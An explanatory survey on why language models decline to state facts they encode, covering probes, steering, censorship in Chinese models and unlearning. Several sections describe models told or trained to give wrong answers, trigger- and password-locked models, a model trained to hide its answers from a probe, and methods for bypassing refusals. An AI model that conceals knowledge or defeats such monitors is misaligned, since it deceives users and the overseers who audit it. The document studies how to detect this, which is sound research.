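# Why language models decline to state what they encode: definitions, evidence and competing explanations

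## What it means to encode a fact and decline to state it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Companies train the model on large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The trained model can encode the answer to a question in its internal states and still refuse to state it. A refusal looks the same from the outside whether or not the model has the answer. Auditors checking for censorship and developers who have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model need to tell the two cases apart.

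GLM-Z1-9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, is an example. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked it 32 questions in English on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive. The model gave detailed, historically accurate answers to all 32, including provocative questions about the 1989 crackdown at Tiananmen Square. In Chinese, it refused to answer questions on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong.

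The English answers rule out the simplest explanation, that the model lacks the facts, but not other explanations. Frank's Chinese set had only 16 questions, all accusatory or provocative, though the English set included equally harsh ones. A fact that a model retrieves easily from an English prompt may also be harder to retrieve from a Chinese one. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining what happens between the question and the reply.

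### Hidden states and the two stages of training

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a small network transforms the result, and the layer adds both contributions to the list it received. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that Kazei (2026) studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state.

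After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state h by a matrix U, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token | text so far) = softmax(Uᵀh)

The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It generates refusals the same way. Whether a reply opens with an apology or with a date depends on hidden states that the model computed from the prompt.

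Training has two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. The second, post-training, adjusts the same parameters using example replies and rewards for the replies that people prefer. Models learn to refuse during post-training. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) point out in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* that base models have learned no refusal mechanism. They also recover some refused answers from the hidden states of post-trained models.

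### Probes, directions and interventions

Nobody can look at 2,048 numbers and see what they stand for, so researchers train a second, much simpler model to do it. They call it a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) sets out the standard recipe: run many texts through the model, save the hidden states, and train a classifier to predict some property of each text from its hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. If the saved hidden states form the rows of a matrix A and the labels form a vector y, a common choice of weights is

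w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. When the probe predicts well, the usual conclusion is that the hidden states carry information about the property. But the score also depends on the probe and on the chosen texts, and a flexible enough probe can simply memorise its examples. Hence the held-out test, which uses questions or categories that the probe never saw in training. Frank, for instance, trained a probe for political sensitivity on five subjects and tested it on a sixth.

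A linear probe's weights pick out a direction, a line in the space of hidden states along which the property varies. Subtracting the average hidden state of one group of texts from that of another gives a direction too. Researchers can then intervene. Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the hidden state, h′ = h + αv. Ablation subtracts the part of h that lies along v, where v has length one:

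h′ = h − α(h·v)v

Setting α = 1 removes the component of h along v, and larger values reverse its sign. Frank used strengths from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B, so "removing" a direction can in practice mean pushing the hidden state to the opposite side. If the model's behaviour changes, and random directions of the same size have no such effect, then the direction has some influence on what the model does, which probe accuracy alone cannot establish.

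### Three things that "the model knows" can mean

People use "the model knows" for three quite different claims, and evidence for one often gets passed off as evidence for another.

The strongest claim, called answer encoding, is that the hidden states contain the answer itself, such as that the year was 1989 or that option C is correct. To support this claim, a study must separate right answers from wrong ones on each question. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic psychology test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions, took the hidden state at the last token of each option, and scored it along a direction that separates correct options from decoys on questions the model answers correctly. The highest-scoring option is treated as the answer the model encodes.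 Dingeto then told eight models to answer contrary to what they knew. The method still identified the correct option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing and 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models did not know.

Request encoding is information about a property of the question, such as its harmfulness or political sensitivity. Frank's probes learned to distinguish 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 matched controls, and they also succeeded on held-out topics. This indicates that the hidden states encode a prompt's sensitivity, but not that the model encodes the history the prompt asks about. For GLM-Z1, the evidence that it encodes the history comes from its English answers.

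A model can also encode information about what it will do next. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) describes probes that use only the hidden states of the input to give early warning that the model will refuse. Kazei trained similar probes to distinguish coming refusals from coming wrong answers. They beat the best prediction from features of the question by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but the 2.2-point gain on Llama 3.2 3B was within the noise. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tests self-prediction without a probe. It asks a model whether it would refuse a request, presents the same request in a fresh conversation, and compares the forecast with the reply. A model could do well on this test just by judging how harmful the request looks, much as an outside reader would. Predicting a refusal, whether with a probe or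 by asking the model, does not show whether the model encodes an answer to the request.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Answer encoding needs a measure that treats the inside of the model and its output alike. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, supplied one. Take a question and a list of candidate answers, some correct and some wrong. A scoring method S gives each candidate a number. The degree of knowledge is then

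K = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer above the wrong one) ÷ (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

K is 1 when every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and random scores give about 0.5. K for a whole fact is the average over all phrasings of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if K is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise.

Everything turns on what S may use. An external method sees only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens: how likely it is to write a given answer, for example, or how likely it is to write "True" when asked whether that answer is correct. An internal method may use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts when some internal method beats the best external one by more than a margin Δ that allows for chance:

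average K (internal) > highest average K (any external method) + Δ

One test question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The list of candidate answers had two correct and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. K is the fraction of those pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. When the candidates were ranked by the probability that the model Gemma 2 9B would write them, "BMW" came first and K was 3/8. Asking the model whether each candidate was true raised K to 5/8. A probe on the model's hidden states ranked all eight pairs correctly.

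Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. The probe beat every external method they tried, by a relative margin of 40% on average. The margin was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

These models tried to answer and wrote something else, so they were not refusing. The definition is still useful for refusals because it specifies what "more inside than outside" means, but the amount of hidden knowledge it identifies falls whenever someone finds a better way to ask. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) suggests that knowledge which seems accessible only to a probe may come out in the right context. The paper's definitions are based only on behaviour. A model encodes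 a fact if it reproduces it more than half the time in at least one of two tasks that supply the original surrounding text. It knows the fact if it answers correctly more than half the time on each of four questions, which vary the wording and the direction of asking. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the 2,150 facts in the test, but could not recall 25 to 33% without step-by-step reasoning. There can therefore be a large gap between what a model stores and what it writes even when it isn't refusing.

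### When a hidden state represents something

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Philosophers of cognitive science have long faced a version of this problem, and Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns their answers into tests for language models. On Harding's account, a pattern of hidden states represents a property if it meets three criteria.

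The first requirement is that the hidden states contain information about the property. This is measured by the mutual information I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), the amount by which the hidden state h reduces uncertainty about the property Z. Nobody can compute H(Z|h) directly for a large model, but a probe's average cross-entropy loss gives an upper bound on it. A probe with low loss on unseen inputs therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

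The criterion of use requires that the system draw on this information to perform its task. Harding's test is to make the hidden state less informative about the property, for every plausible way of decoding it, without changing the other information it carries. If the output gets worse, the system was using the information. Such an intervention is hard to carry out because the same numbers in the hidden state carry information about many properties at once.

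Harding's remaining criterion, misrepresentation, requires that the hidden state can represent the property incorrectly. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. The explanation makes sense only if the model can represent a noun as a verb.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) keeps Harding's criteria of information and use, splits them into four conditions, and drops the criterion of misrepresentation. Yetman argues that an error in a representation need not explain a failure, because a map of Toronto on which only the highways are correct will still serve a driver who stays on them. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, whereas a map should help explain someone's journeys all over the city.

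That second dispute matters for refusals because a model that refuses is, almost by definition, not using the answer to write its reply. If use had to show up in the refusal itself, no model could represent an answer it declines to give. On Yetman's broader view, it is enough that the same information guides behaviour elsewhere, such as GLM-Z1's replies in English. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) lends this view some support by stressing the downstream parts of a system that use a state to guide further processing. It also holds that anyone who moves from the engineer's loose use of "representation" to the philosopher's must explain what fixes a representation's content.

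### What counts as declining

A refusal is an output in which a model openly declines to answer. Models also leave questions unanswered in other ways, several of which Pan and Xu documented in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. With prompts in Chinese, the Chinese models refused at rates from 10% (ChatGLM) to about 60% (BaiChuan), while the models from outside China refused 0 to 2.8% of the time.

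Many replies that were not refusals still failed to convey the answer. Some disputed the question. For example, one model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others avoided the question, including one that described internet censorship as lawful management and left out the Great Firewall. Some contained fabrications, such as a reply that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

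That last reply may reflect ignorance rather than a cover-up, since Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese text on which companies train models. There is stronger evidence against ignorance for Qwen3 models. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that these models often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods about subjects such as Falun Gong but occasionally answer correctly, which a model without the facts would be unlikely to do.

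Pan and Xu's count of refusals may also include honest admissions of ignorance, because their category covers replies that express an inability to answer. The wording of a reply is a poor guide to whether the model knows the answer. In Kazei's experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, all 147 refusals came on questions about events after the model's training data ended. When Kazei steered the hidden states away from refusal, most of the refusals became confident wrong answers, while answers that had been correct stayed correct. In most of these refusals, then, the model was not withholding a fact it encoded.

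### A working definition

With both halves in place, the claim that a model encodes an answer and declines to state it comes down to four conditions:

1. The information is readable. A probe can recover the answer from the hidden states while the model processes the question it refuses.
2. The reading generalises. The probe succeeds on questions it never saw in training, and does clearly better than on questions whose answers the model never learned.
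3. The model uses the information. Changing the relevant part of the hidden state changes the model's answers in some setting in which it does answer.
4. The output withholds it. The model openly declines, where it could have answered, evaded or made something up.

The first two conditions correspond to Harding's criterion of information, and the third to use in Yetman's broader sense. The list doesn't include misrepresentation, but the encoded answer can be false, so someone has to check it against the world before calling it a fact.

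Studies skip the third condition most often. Dingeto tested it on questions the model could answer, by adding the recognition direction at the tokens of a wrong option. Gemma-2-9b then chose that option with probability 0.189, compared with 0.005 for random directions. This is good evidence that the direction can influence the choice, though the effect is modest. Dingeto does not claim that the model needs the direction to answer.

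GLM-Z1 meets the fourth condition, and its English answers make it plausible that it meets the others. But Frank's probes tested for political sensitivity, so they cannot show whether the answer is present in the hidden states when the model refuses in Chinese.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a researcher has 200 four-option questions on a sensitive subject and five models, A to E. Each model first answers all the questions in one setting, then refuses 180 of them in the setting under study. For each model, the researcher trains a probe on other questions that the model answers correctly, then applies it to the 180 refused questions. As a baseline, the researcher applies the same probe to 200 matched questions about events after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have learned the answers. Chance accuracy is 0.25 throughout.

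| Model | Accuracy when answering freely | Refusal rate | Probe accuracy on refused questions | Probe accuracy on never-known questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.32 | Will not say |
| B | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.32 | Cannot say |
| C | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.76 | Undetermined |
| D | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.32 | Undetermined |
| E | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.32 | Undetermined |

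The refusal rate is the same in every row, so it does no work in telling the models apart.

Model A is right on 88% of the questions it answers. If it guesses at random whenever it lacks the answer, it has the answer to about (0.88 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 84% of those questions. Its probe is right on 82% of the refused questions, compared with a baseline of 32%, which is above chance because the wording of the options gives a little away. If the probe only matches that baseline where the answer is missing, it reads a real answer on about (0.82 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32) = 74% of the refused questions. With samples of this size, each probe score has an uncertainty of six or seven percentage points, far less than the 50-point gap between the probe and the baseline. If steering along the probe's direction also shifts model A's free answers, and steering along random directions does not, then all four conditions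 hold.

Model B guesses when it answers freely, and its probe does no better on the refused questions than on questions whose answers it never knew. The natural verdict is "cannot say", provided the same probe works on harmless questions that B can answer. Otherwise the probe may be broken. Dingeto found nearly this pattern in gemma-2-9b after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.39, with a baseline of 0.35. The test does not distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had.

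The probe for model C scores almost as high as the one for model A, but it also scores 0.76 on the baseline questions, whose answers model C cannot have encoded. It must therefore be detecting something else. Perhaps the correct options are longer or more specific.

Model D's results resemble what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge. The probe finds the answers, but the model does not produce them even when free to do so. It may be unable to recall them, or it may be withholding them in the "free" setting too. The four numbers in its row are consistent with either explanation.

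Model E can give the answers in one setting, but the probe does not detect them when the model refuses. The answers may be present in a form that a linear probe misses, or the model may never retrieve them because the refusal starts first.

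## Evidence that refused answers remain in the model

To show that a model is withholding an answer, researchers must first address the possibility that it never learned one. This is a serious possibility for Chinese models asked about Chinese politics, because developers trained them partly on text that censors had already filtered.

### Could the knowledge simply be missing?

According to the missing-knowledge account, a model refuses or makes things up about a subject such as Tiananmen because its training text contained too little about it. The rival view is that the developer trained the model to withhold information. Pan and Xu explain that China's rules for generative AI require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, which gives developers a reason to do this.

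Pan and Xu put the same questions to the models in English and in Chinese. If gaps in Chinese text caused the refusals, a model should refuse less often in English. The models did refuse less often in English, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese models and the rest. Pan and Xu also classed 30 of their 145 questions as less sensitive after checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information on them. On those 30, the difference between Chinese and foreign models shrank. They conclude that training text, market preferences and technical limits cannot explain the whole difference.

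The comparison with less sensitive questions is a weaker test of ignorance than it looks. Censors remove sensitive material, so a model with gaps in its knowledge would also do well on the 30 milder questions and badly on the rest. The comparison between languages is better, but it assumes that the model was trained on uncensored English text. Pan and Xu cite a report by China's internet regulator that the company BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and tightened its rules for collecting web pages. Regulation can therefore leave gaps in a model's knowledge as well as make it refuse to answer, and a study designed to detect regulation's influence won't distinguish between these effects.

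The same problem affects the evidence from timing. ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in the study released before the rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the other three. Pan and Xu call the pattern suggestive but note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it. They can set aside the explanation that the questions were too recent, because they compiled them in June 2023 and a Chinese model from 2025 still refused over a third of them.

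Training text can shape a language model's political answers. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, reports that an open-weight model gave more positive answers about China's political institutions and leaders after further training on media coordinated by the Chinese state. Nobody had trained the model to withhold anything, so a flattering answer is not by itself evidence of hidden knowledge. But the experiment measured the slant of the answers, and a model can acquire a slant without losing any facts.

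### Asking the same model again

The most direct way to rebut the missing-knowledge account is to get the model to state the facts. Casademunt and colleagues did this with two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and the Dalai Lama. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and a grading model scored every reply for accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using ten to tune their methods and the other 90 as the test. To obtain reference facts, they had GPT-4.1 mini answer each question 20 times. They kept claims that appeared at least three times and that Gemini 3 Flash judged correct, which left more than 1,500 facts whose accuracy depends on agreement between models.

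The scoring rule favoured questions that the model answered falsely over questions that it refused. A refusal counted as 50, so a question that Qwen3-32B always refused averaged 50. A question that it answered falsely four times and correctly once averaged 20, and was much more likely to be selected. Casademunt and colleagues say they preferred questions that drew both lies and true answers. As a result, only 6% of Qwen3-32B's replies in the test were refusals, and 18% of the smaller model's. The study also cannot show how often these models lie about China in general, because it selected the questions on which one of the models did worst.

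On these questions, 37% of Qwen3-32B's replies contradicted at least one reference fact, as did 45% of the smaller model's. But both models also repeatedly stated the true facts. The researchers sampled ten replies to each question and counted a fact as recovered if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. They then tried to make the models more forthcoming, using methods that included changing the prompt, further training on examples of honesty, and steering.

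| Model | Facts stated in a single reply | Facts recovered from ten replies | Facts recovered from ten replies with the most effective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 68.8% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 14.1% | 26.5% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 14.8% | 26.1% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.5% | 41.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.4% | 39.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (source of the facts) | 82.0% | 97.8% | not tested |

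Asking Qwen3-32B ten times recovered over two thirds of the facts. The smaller model needed more than repeated asking, and did best after extra training on honesty examples. Those examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so they could not have taught it the missing facts. This is strong evidence against the missing-knowledge account for most of the facts in the set. The rise from 26.5% to 73.2% is too large for the easy facts to explain, such as that Li Hongzhi founded Falun Gong.

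About a quarter of the facts remain unaccounted for in the smaller model. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the model's low scores could reflect either stronger censorship or weaker general ability. They also tested versions of both models that other developers had altered to stop them refusing. The altered version of the smaller model refused less than 1% of the time, but the share of its replies containing a falsehood rose from 45% to 58%.

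### Can a model recognise its own false answers?

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to judge whether their own replies were false. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false replies a model identifies as false and the share of truthful replies it identifies as truthful. Guessing gives 50%. When the researchers presented the replies as another model's work, Qwen3-32B scored 86% and the smaller model 83%. GPT-4.1 mini, which is not censored on these subjects, scored 92% and 96% on the same two sets of replies.

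The result depended on how the question was asked. When asked directly whether its last reply was inaccurate, Qwen3-32B scored 75%. The smaller model scored 34%, because it called truthful replies inaccurate more often than it did false ones. The test also excluded ambiguous replies, which made the task easier. And a model might recognize a false reply by its official phrasing, without encoding the fact that the reply conceals. The judgements support the other results well, but they would be weak evidence alone.

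Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which can partly reveal a conflict between what they encode and what they state. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its final answers and reports that they diverged most on politically sensitive prompts, particularly those that mentioned the Chinese government or contained language that might mobilise people.

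### Before and after post-training

If the facts are in the model, removing whatever blocks them should produce correct answers. Frank tried this by ablating the direction for political sensitivity in four models, and reports that three of them (GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini) then answered accurately. But human coders rated only slightly more replies accurate after the ablation (17 of 32) than before it (15 of 32), and partly factual replies rose from five to seven. Most of these models' replies were at least partly factual before the ablation, which is evidence against the explanation that the models lacked the facts.

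In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the ablation made the replies worse. Of 96 replies, only one was accurate, while 39% described the wrong event and 20% gave the wrong date. The model substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. Frank proposes that Qwen3-8B encodes political sensitivity and historical facts along overlapping directions, so removing one damages the other. Taken alone, the result would be equally consistent with the model not knowing the facts.

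A small experiment on the base version of that model helps to decide between them. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, compared the probability of a true statement with that of the likeliest of several false ones:

margin = log P(true statement) − highest log P(false statement)

A positive margin means that the model favors the true answer. Qwen3-8B-Base had a positive margin on eight of nine neutrally worded items, including one on the use of troops against protesters in 1989, so it had learned at least the central facts before any post-training. Across all 31 items, however, the margin was positive on only 14.

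Sanchez describes the failures as suppression and attributes them to the harsher wording of the other items. But those items also state different facts. For instance, the harshest Tiananmen item states that China censors discussion of the massacre. More importantly, post-training cannot explain why a base model prefers a false statement, because a base model has not yet learned to refuse. Slanted or missing training text can explain that preference.

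Post-training seems to change how some models process politically sensitive subjects. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 models from before and after post-training. The researchers trained the base model to reproduce the post-trained model's hidden states on harmless text, then looked for subjects on which the two still differed. Of all the groups of prompts, those about sensitive Chinese politics produced the largest difference. In a pair of Llama 2 models from the American company Meta, the same prompts produced a smaller difference than the average for harmless prompts. This fits a sensitivity that arose in post-training, though the comparison cannot show that anyone installed it on purpose.

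Missing knowledge therefore seems to be only a partial explanation. It may explain some falsehoods and some of the facts that no method recovered, but not why a model would state a fact in one reply and contradict it in the next.

### Reading numbers that models refuse to give

All this evidence comes from what models write or which statements they prefer, and much of it concerns falsehoods. Shrivastava and Holtzman instead studied cases where models openly refused to answer, and looked for the withheld information in the models' hidden states.

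The researchers asked the models for numbers, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation, the percentage of them with a criminal record, or a country's homicide rate. The questions covered 222 countries and territories, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. The models were the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi-6B, all small by current standards. On average, the models refused 63% of the questions, ranging from 48% for Yi-6B to 88% for Gemma 2 2B.

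The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers bypassed the refusals, using two different methods, and recorded the number that the model gave for each country, occupation or person.
2. Separately, they gave the model a neutral sentence stating only that a document describes the entity, and saved the hidden state at the last token.
3. They trained a linear probe to predict the number from that hidden state, and tested it on entities that they had left out of the training.

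The neutral sentence does not mention IQ or crime, so if the probe can predict the number, the model must compute something related to it from the name of the occupation or country alone.

Shrivastava and Holtzman measured success with the Pearson correlation between predictions and answers, which is 1 when the two fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. For Gemma 2 9B, correlations were around 0.7 for most attributes, meaning that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for about half (0.7 squared) of the variation in the answers. Some correlations exceeded 0.9. The two smaller models did considerably worse, though many of their correlations were around 0.6. For the average IQ of a country, the correlation exceeded 0.8 across models.

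Shrivastava and Holtzman trained the probe to predict what the model would say, right or wrong. A high correlation therefore shows a stable association between a name and a number, but not that the number is accurate. There is no reliable figure for the average IQ of a plumber or the attractiveness of a country, and the researchers neither have nor endorse true values for their attributes.

It also leaves open what the probe detects. The hidden state for "surgeon" presumably carries information about income, schooling and prestige. A probe could use any of these to predict the IQ that the model will give, even if the hidden state contains no IQ because the model only works one out when someone makes it answer.

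The invented people provide a rough check. A model cannot have learned anything about them, so probes that depend on what it has learned should do worse on them. The probes did much worse on invented people than on countries and occupations, but they also did badly on real political leaders, whose heights and numbers of children are matters of fact. Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest that the models may have no linear representation of these attributes, or that the answers may vary too much for a single probe to capture.

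The reported results look stronger than they are for two reasons. First, the correlation for each attribute comes from whichever of several dozen layers scored highest on the held-out entities, which favours layers that happened to do well on them. Second, the models did not refuse every question. Gemma 2 9B never refused to estimate the yearly income of an occupation, and refused only 10% of the time when asked what share of its workers were women. Success on those attributes is therefore little evidence about what that model knows but refuses to state. The average IQ of an occupation, which it refused to estimate 80% of the time, is a better test.

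### How much comes from the bypass itself?

A model pressed for a number may make one up on the spot. To test for this, Shrivastava and Holtzman trained new probes on the model's hidden states from the bypass prompt instead of the neutral sentence. If the prompt contributes nothing to the number, the new probes should do no better than the old ones.

With one of the two bypass methods, they did better almost everywhere, with correlations rising by more than 0.1. A rise from 0.7 to 0.8, for example, increases the explained variation from 49% to 64%. With the other method, the change ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9. Shrivastava and Holtzman acknowledge that the models may be confabulating in response to the prompt, but later describe the improvement as surprisingly small. The figures suggest that the number was partly predictable from the name already and partly a product of the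 situation in which the model had to answer.

Comparison with base models gives better evidence that the associations predate post-training. A base model answers such questions without a bypass. The researchers trained probes on the base model's hidden states and answers, then applied them unchanged to the post-trained model. For many attributes, these probes predicted the post-trained model's numbers about as well as probes trained directly on that model. They worked best on countries and often failed on political leaders and invented people. Where they succeeded, the association must have existed before the model learned to refuse, and post-training must have left it largely unchanged. The result fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, an earlier proposal that post-training mostly changes a model's style.

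Shrivastava and Holtzman also looked for signs that the models use the associations. They asked which of two entities had more of an attribute, for 15,000 random pairs per attribute, and turned the choices into a score s for each entity with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(model picks i over j) = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

An entity that wins most of its comparisons gets a high score. The researchers then checked whether the probe's predictions ranked the entities in the same order as these scores. In Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation was above 0.7 both for the IQ of occupations and for their share of women, again at the best layer.

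The models' numbers and comparisons agree, which would be odd if they were making up each answer separately. But the models usually refuse the comparisons too, so the researchers had to bypass refusals here as well. They also did not test whether changing the hidden states changes the choices. That kind of test is needed to show that the models use the information, which is the third condition of the working definition.

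### Picking out the right answer among decoys

Dingeto worked with questions that have a known correct answer, and did intervene. The recognition direction w comes from a contrast between the correct option and its decoys. With x as the hidden state at an option's last token, and K as a set of questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to conceal, Dingeto computes

w = average over K of [x(correct option) − mean of x(wrong options)]

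The subtraction takes place within each question, so it cancels whatever the options have in common, such as the subject. What survives the averaging is the difference between correct and incorrect options that recurs across questions. To read a new question, the method scores each option j as

rⱼ = xⱼ · w

and picks the highest. The method needs little data. With only ten known questions to compute w, it identified the concealed answer in Gemma 2 9B 82% of the time.

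In the main test, eight models were told to give answers that contradicted what they knew. For all eight, the score for recognizing the concealed answer was at least 0.40 higher than the score on questions whose answers they did not know.

With only two options, a probe can score well without detecting the answer the model withholds. It can instead detect which answer the model is about to give and choose the other. Dingeto built a two-option probe of this kind that scored 0.985, but it fell to chance when trained on honest answers and tested on deceptive ones. The contrast method passed the same test.

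Of these studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that models use what they encode, because adding w at the tokens of a wrong option sometimes led Gemma 2 9B to choose that option. Adding the direction that makes the model output the option's letter had no effect at those tokens, so w does not simply push the model towards saying "B". The steering usually failed in both models, and Microsoft's phi-4 followed it 12.2% of the time. A separate experiment removed w to test whether the models need it, but the results were inconclusive.

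A failed attempt to read answers from a model's hidden states is harder to interpret than a successful one. On Gemma 3, recognition was initially 0.389 because a few very large numbers in each hidden state outweighed the rest. Recognition rose to 0.735 after Dingeto put all the dimensions on the same scale. Without that correction, an auditor could have concluded that the model encoded little about the answers.

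### Hidden answers and erased ones

Dingeto's most useful result for auditors is a contrast between models that hide answers and models whose developers tried to remove the answers. Dingeto trained one of the hiding models to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger. Two others came from other researchers. One shows its abilities only when given a password, and the other went through circuit-breaking, training that disrupts a model's processing of protected material. The removal methods were RMU, which scrambles the hidden states for the unwanted material, and NPO, which trains the model to treat the unwanted answers as bad ones.

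| What happened to the model | Recognition of the correct answer | Recognition on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt told it to answer wrongly (eight models) | 0.70–0.87 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Training to answer wrongly without a trigger (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Password lock (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-breaking (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| RMU unlearning (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.39, down from 0.85 | 0.35 |
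| RMU unlearning, biology (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.36, down from 0.85 | 0.35 |
| NPO unlearning, biology (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.38, down from 0.85 | 0.35 |

The separation is wide but not perfect. In another model, Zephyr-7B, recognition fell from 0.91 to 0.46 after RMU and to 0.51 after NPO, which looks more like partial removal. Unlearning also affected subjects it was supposed to leave alone. When Dingeto removed only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 2 9B, recognition on cybersecurity fell to 0.34, below its baseline of 0.42, but it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry.

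Dingeto uses "erased" to mean only that no prompt, password or trigger brings the knowledge back. Other researchers have recovered much of the supposedly forgotten material with a little further training, and Dingeto does not dispute their findings. RMU also alters the hidden states that the probe reads, so a low score could mean that the knowledge is gone or that it has moved out of the probe's reach. The probe scored 0.75 in a control test on the unlearned Gemma model, so it had not stopped working, but this doesn't rule out a more local displacement.

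Developers could also train a model to score low. Dingeto trained one to hide its answers from both the probe and the user. Recognition dropped to the baseline, but the model still answered correctly 71% of the time when given its trigger. High recognition is therefore good evidence that a model has an answer, but low recognition is evidence that it lacks one only if nobody trained it to defeat the test.

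In an audit, nobody may have marked which answers the model knows. Dingeto's detector for this situation compares the score of the best-recognised option with that of the option the model actually chose:

D = highest rⱼ − r(chosen option)

A large D suggests that the model recognised one answer and gave another. Dingeto measured how well D works by the probability that a randomly chosen concealed answer gets a higher D than a randomly chosen unknown one, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was 0.72 for the model with the trigger, compared with 0.65 for a detector that used only the model's behaviour. D also did better than the behavioural detector on the password-locked model (0.89 against 0.85), but slightly worse on the circuit-broken one (0.85 against 0.86). Looking inside a model helps most when it gives wrong answers confidently, and adds less when its uncertainty already shows in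 the output.

In most of Dingeto's cases, a prompt or training made the model choose a wrong answer rather than refuse. None of the main experiments measured recognition on questions that an ordinary post-trained model openly declined to answer, so they do not test the fourth condition of the working definition.

The method allows such a test, because a model computes the hidden states at the options before it writes the first word of its reply. The probe could read them whether the model then answers or refuses. The result is hard to predict from the existing cases. A model that lies on instruction has to process the question to avoid the right answer, whereas a model that refuses might react to the subject and never work out which option is correct. Shrivastava and Holtzman's probes did find traces of refused answers, but in hidden states taken from a neutral sentence, which gave the model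 nothing to refuse.

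## The sceptical case: when a probe shows less than it seems to

A probe can score highly on refused questions even if the model does not encode the answers. The probe may have memorised its training examples or picked up cues from the wording of the questions. In other cases, the information may also be available in the model's output, so finding it does not require a probe. Sceptics argue that many published gaps between what models encode and what they state have one of these three explanations.

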